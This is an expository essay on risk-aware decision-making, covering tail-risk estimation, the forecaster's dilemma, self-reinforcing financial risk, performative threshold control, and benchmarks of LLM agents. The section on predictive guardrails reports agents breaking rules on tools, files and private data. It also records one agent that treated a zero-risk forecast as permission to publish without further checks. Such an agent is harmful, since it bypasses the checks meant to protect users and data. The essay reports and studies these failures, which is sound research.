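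The reply is right in principle, but it requires accurate probabilities for disasters, which the agent has the least data about. If a warehouse has a 1% chance of fire each year, there is a 37% chance that 100 years of records include no fire. Small errors in the probabilities also affect the CVaR more than the expected loss. If the owner puts the chance of a fire at 0.9% instead of 1%, the expected loss is off by $100, but the CVaR at 1% is off by $10,000. In general, assigning a share e of the probability to the wrong outcomes can change the expected loss by at most e times the range of possible losses, but it can change the CVaR at level q by up to e/q times that range.

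*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) shows this limit with a robot that can observe only part of its situation. A safe path costs 1 per step, while a shorter one leads through an obstacle, and each collision costs 100. Once the possible error in the probabilities is as large as the tail share q, the guaranteed bounds on CVaR span the full range of possible costs. The robot can still tell the paths apart because it estimates their costs at about 2 and 200, but it no longer has a guarantee.

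Because of the optimizer's curse, the action that looks best will often be one whose chance of disaster the agent has underestimated.

An agent that cares only about value at risk doesn't need a full probability distribution. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describe how it can use a set of outcomes that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. The agent picks the action whose worst result within the set is best, and its actual result will be at least that good 95% of the time. The notes prove that with the right choice of set, this rule finds the best action by the value-at-risk standard. But that standard works badly for the warehouse, because "no fire" is correct 99% of the time. A set containing only that outcome is therefore large enough, and the owner would do without a guard.

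### What a model has to preserve

The simulators that Dann, Mansour and Mohri proposed are meant to give every policy its correct expected value. Even if they did this perfectly, an agent that cares about risk could still choose badly. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) shows this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0, and the second gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so an agent that always takes the second action gets a total anywhere between −2 and 2, with all values equally likely.

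Now suppose a simplified model predicts that both actions always pay 0. It gives every policy the correct expected value of 0. But in the worst 10% of cases, always gambling has an average total of −1.8, not the 0 that the model predicts. An agent that uses this model to maximize its average total in the worst cases therefore has no reason to avoid the gamble. The smaller the share of worst cases it plans for, the more it can lose, because always gambling has an average total of −2 + 2q in the worst share q of cases.

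Kastner and colleagues prove that models that preserve only expected values are guaranteed to be adequate only for goals that rank policies by expected value. A model that preserves the whole distribution of total reward for every policy is adequate for any measure of risk, but learning one is generally infeasible.

A compromise is to make the model reproduce only a few chosen statistics. If an agent wants a high mean and a low variance, a model that gets both right for every policy is enough. In three small test environments, Kastner and colleagues trained 20 models that preserved only the mean of the total reward and 20 that also preserved the mean of its square. They used the models to plan for a high CVaR, here the average over the worst half of cases. The models with the extra statistic led to better results in all three environments, even though two statistics don't determine CVaR exactly.

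They then tried the method on simulated options trading, with only 10,000 interactions to learn from. The agent focused on a chosen share of the worst cases. For nearly all the shares tested below about 80%, the method beat an existing risk-averse method that doesn't use a model. A model that preserved only expected values did poorly when the share was small. Adding irrelevant features to the environment increased the method's advantage over a model that tried to fit everything, because that model used up capacity fitting those features.

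A model can also lose safety information before it makes a prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that two histories can imply the same future reward but differ in something an agent needs to know to act safely. For example, a robot might forget the position of an obstacle that has passed out of view. The robot then predicts a clear path, chooses it, and may have too little time to stop when the obstacle reappears.

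### Judging forecasters only by disasters

Average accuracy reveals little about how well forecasters predict disasters, so it seems natural to judge them on disasters directly. After the 2008 financial crisis, journalists celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An appeals court later cleared the scientists.

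Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain why this kind of judgement rewards exaggeration. If people check a forecaster's record only in years with a flood, the forecaster can get a perfect record by predicting a flood every year. More generally, suppose a forecaster believes that outcome y has probability g(y), and the client multiplies an ordinary proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. The forecaster then does best by announcing probabilities proportional to

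w(y) × g(y).

If only extreme outcomes count, the best forecast gives all the probability to extreme outcomes.

In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A third of the variance came from a signal that a good forecaster could see, and the rest was noise. They compared a perfect forecaster, who used the signal correctly, with one who ignored it and an "extremist" who saw the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast.

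| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Weighted proper score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best when only the highest outcomes count. Most very high outcomes are partly due to unforeseeable luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. If the signal is strong enough, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases, so the dilemma arises mainly where events are hard to predict.

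The last column uses a score that emphasises extremes without rewarding exaggeration. For each threshold z, a forecast implies a probability F(z) that the outcome will be no higher than z. The score adds up the squared errors of these probabilities,

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome y is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Here the weight w depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so a forecaster who keeps predicting extremes also pays for it in ordinary cases. With all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, which only 5% of outcomes exceed, the extremist's score is about 30 times as bad as the perfect forecaster's.

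Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell forecasters apart. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues tested whether different scores could identify the correct one of two distributions. When the weighted scores focused on very extreme outcomes, the standard logarithmic score succeeded much more often than they did, because it also used the information in ordinary outcomes.

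If people act on warnings, judging forecasters only by the disasters that happen also ignores every disaster that a warning prevented.

### When everyone uses the same risk model

Risk forecasts can also cause the losses they are meant to guard against. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, introduce the idea with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in 2000. People push slightly to the left and right as they walk, and when thousands walk independently, these pushes should nearly cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which made it move more. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then grew sharply when ten more were added.

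Market outcomes depend on what the other participants do, as in poker, but most financial risk models treat the market like a roulette wheel, which bets don't affect. For example, a bank sells assets if its value at risk exceeds a limit. If many banks hold similar assets and use similar models, a fall in prices makes them all sell at once, which lowers prices further.

Suppose that if every firm followed such a rule, each 1% fall in prices would trigger enough selling to cause a further fall of 0.9%. If only a share s of firms follow it, the further fall is 0.9s%. After bad news that would lower prices by 2% on its own, the total fall F satisfies

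F = 2 + 0.9s × F, so F = 2/(1 − 0.9s).

| Share of firms following the rule | Total fall in prices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 20% |

A risk model fitted when a tenth of firms used the rule would correctly predict a fall of 2.2%. If every other firm then adopted the rule because it had worked, the same news would cause a fall nine times as large. This could happen without any firm being reckless, since each would only be cutting its own risk.

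Danielsson and Shin see this pattern in the stock market crash of October 1987. Funds with about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the market's value, were using portfolio insurance, which limits losses by selling shares as prices fall and buying them back as prices rise. The method assumes that the fund can always sell near the current price. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. Based on their models, the funds needed to sell around $12 billion of shares, but they had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend. On Monday there were too few buyers for the remaining orders, and much of the market stopped functioning.

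*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) gives a mathematical model in which predictions of risk are self-consistent. Financial firms decide how much to hold based on how volatile they expect prices to be, and their trading then produces exactly that volatility. The firms don't mind risk, but regulations require each firm to keep its value at risk below its capital. In the main example, prices would have an annual volatility of 40% without these firms. When the firms have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and keep volatility below that level. After losses reduce their capital, the limits force them to sell, and volatility rises far above 40%. Unrelated assets also begin to fall together because the same firms are selling them.

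The trading therefore makes markets calmer most of the time but makes extreme falls worse. A forecaster who treats risk as coming from outside tends to underestimate it in calm periods and overestimate it during a crisis. A long calm period may look like evidence that the risk model works, and it encourages firms to take on more risk.

Other simulations support the mechanism. Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, found that prices had deeper and longer slumps when value-at-risk limits were widespread. In a simulation by Llacay (2017), such limits raised volatility when enough traders reached them at the same time. But in a model by Daníelsson and Zigrand (2003), risk-sensitive regulation can lower the risk to the financial system as a whole by curbing excessive borrowing, though it also raises volatility and may leave buyers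 and sellers unable to agree on a price. Whether the regulation does more good than harm depends on how much of the original danger came from excessive borrowing.

### Lowering a threshold step by step

An agent that knows its decisions will change the data can leave a safety margin for that change. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for choosing a single threshold, such as how low an applicant's predicted risk must be for a lender to approve a loan automatically. The threshold λ runs from 0 to 1, with higher values being more cautious. At 1, the lender approves no loans automatically and so loses nothing on automatic approvals.

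The lender sets a limit on its expected loss and starts at the most cautious threshold. In each round it collects data under the current threshold λ, and for each lower threshold λ′ it calculates

estimated loss at λ′ + allowance for sampling error + τ(λ − λ′).

It moves to the lowest threshold that keeps this total within the limit. The last term is a safety margin, which is needed because applicants will react to the new threshold, and it grows with the size of the step. τ must be at least equal to the sensitivity, the fastest rate at which the distribution of losses can shift as the threshold changes. The process stops when the next step would be smaller than a preset minimum.

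Suppose the limit is 0.10, the allowance for sampling error is 0.02 and τ is 0.5. The lender starts at λ = 1 and estimates from its data that the loss would be 0.02 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.85.

| Current threshold | Proposed threshold | Estimated loss | Sampling error | Safety margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
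| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.045 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.09 |

The lender can't go straight to 0.85, but it can move to 0.9 and collect new data there. Some applicants have adapted by then, so the estimated loss at 0.85 rises to 0.045. But the margin is smaller because the new data already include most of the reaction, so the lender can now move to 0.85.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the lender chooses in advance, every threshold it uses along the way keeps the expected loss within the limit. The final threshold's expected loss is also within a chosen distance of the limit, so the threshold is not much more cautious than necessary. Repeated retraining lacks this protection and may produce very bad models before it reaches a stable one.

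The test used a public set of credit records, sampled to include equal numbers of people with and without a serious delinquency. Simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that was enough for automatic approval. Each round used 2,000 applicants, and the method had to keep the expected loss at or below 0.3 at least 90% of the time. The sensitivity was at most 1.38. The method met this requirement when τ was at or above the sensitivity, and also at some lower values, including 0.5. Higher values of τ made the lender take smaller steps and more rounds.

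A second experiment limited the average loss in the worst 10% of cases to 0.25. Only 6.4% of borrowers had a serious delinquency, and each delinquency cost the lender a random amount between 0 and 1. Approving everyone would lose about 0.03 per borrower on average but about 0.32 in the worst tenth, so a limit on the overall average would have revealed little about the worst losses. The method again kept the risk within the limit, but it needed 10,000 applicants per round because most borrowers had no losses and provided little information. The safety margin also had to be ten times the sensitivity, since a change in the data can affect the average loss in the worst tenth up to ten times as strongly as the overall average.

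The guarantee depends on choosing a large enough τ, and a lender doesn't normally know how strongly applicants will react. The method also requires data on how loans just beyond the current threshold would turn out. The researchers had this information for everyone in their records. A real lender might not have it if its staff reject many of the applications that the system doesn't approve automatically.

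### Agents that forecast the harm of their own actions

Software agents built on language models choose from far more actions than a lender with one threshold does, so developers have begun to add a model that forecasts, before the agent acts, what harm the action would do. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four language models in two environments, one for digital office work and one for simulated household tasks. In the main tests, the same language model both chose the actions and forecast their consequences.

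Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no separate forecasts. In the second, it could ask for a forecast but was free to ignore it. In the third, the system checked its actions and blocked any whose forecast risk was too high, and the agent then had to propose something else. In the office tasks, the safety score measured how well agents followed rules on tools, files and private information. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

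| Agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, optional forecasts | Safety, blocking | Task completion, no forecasts | Task completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer at office work, while optional forecasts made two of them less safe. In the household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33%, but lowered it for the other three agents. Blocking also increased computing, measured by the amount of text processed, about sixfold in the office tasks and threefold in the household tasks.

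One reason for the mixed results is that the forecasts missed many risks. Zhao and colleagues had seven models forecast the risk of recorded actions, up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks. Models with high overall accuracy often had low recall, the share of risky actions they flagged. This can happen when risky actions are rare. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. For several models, recall fell sharply beyond the first action even though accuracy held steady. Some less accurate models were better at finding risks.

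The agents also made poor use of the forecasts they got. In the office tasks, they asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of cases, and then changed their next action about 90% of the time. But for every model, at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

To test whether the content of the forecasts mattered, the researchers replaced the explanations given to Qwen with unrelated text but kept the decision to block or allow each action. Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5, so the blocking itself seems to have produced much of the safety gain. When they reversed the forecasts, so that the system blocked actions it considered safe and allowed those it considered risky, the safety score was 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score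 alone doesn't show that forecasts are useful.

Even perfect information about the next action didn't prevent violations later in the task. When the system tried out each of Qwen's proposed actions in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. A forecast of low risk can also raise the risk by making the agent less careful. In one recorded case, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as permission to publish something and made no further checks.

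### The best forecaster gave the worst advice

An agent needs to know what its options would lead to, which can be a different skill from predicting what will happen. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, measured the two separately using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations trade, fight and do research. They generated 475 game worlds and asked eleven language models three kinds of question about them:

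- What will happen, such as how large a civilisation's economy will be?
- What is hidden, such as how aggressive a civilisation is?
- What would change if someone edited the game, for instance by adding gold to a treasury?

Because the researchers could save a game and run it with and without the edit, they knew roughly what each edit did. They scored the predicted effects with

1 − (total error in the predicted effects)/(total size of the real effects),

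which is 0 for a model that always predicts no effect. In the standard setting, all eleven models scored below 0. Claude Opus 5 came closest, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. Most models did better than chance at predicting whether an edit would raise or lower a quantity, but they often exaggerated the size of the change. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice as large as the real effect. The models also reacted to edits that the researchers had designed to do almost nothing. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities, yet it did slightly worse than chance at inferring civilisations' traits.

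The researchers then tested whether good forecasters give good advice. An agent run by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made a plan and reviewed it, and four language models separately suggested improvements. The researchers ran each plan four times for 20 turns in 36 worlds. The first three columns below show how far each adviser got from a simple baseline towards an estimate of the best possible score. The last column compares the plans made with each adviser's advice to the plans the agent reviewed by itself.

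| Adviser | Forecasting what will happen | Inferring what is hidden | Predicting effects of edits | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster of the four advisers and the only one whose advice made the plans worse on average. The researchers conclude that good advice depends on inferring hidden facts and predicting effects. Their figures support the claim about inference better. The advisers rank in the same order for inference as for the usefulness of their advice, but Sol, which gave the best advice, scored lowest for predicting effects. Four advisers are also too few to establish a pattern. In a longer test in 76 worlds, an agent with Kimi's forecasts and advice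 scored higher on average than an agent with no help.

Advice about risk helped the agent in one of the recorded games and hurt it in another. In the first, the agent had mistaken a conditional probability of losing cities for a certainty. Opus corrected the mistake and advised spending the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In the second, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the civilisation fell behind in research.
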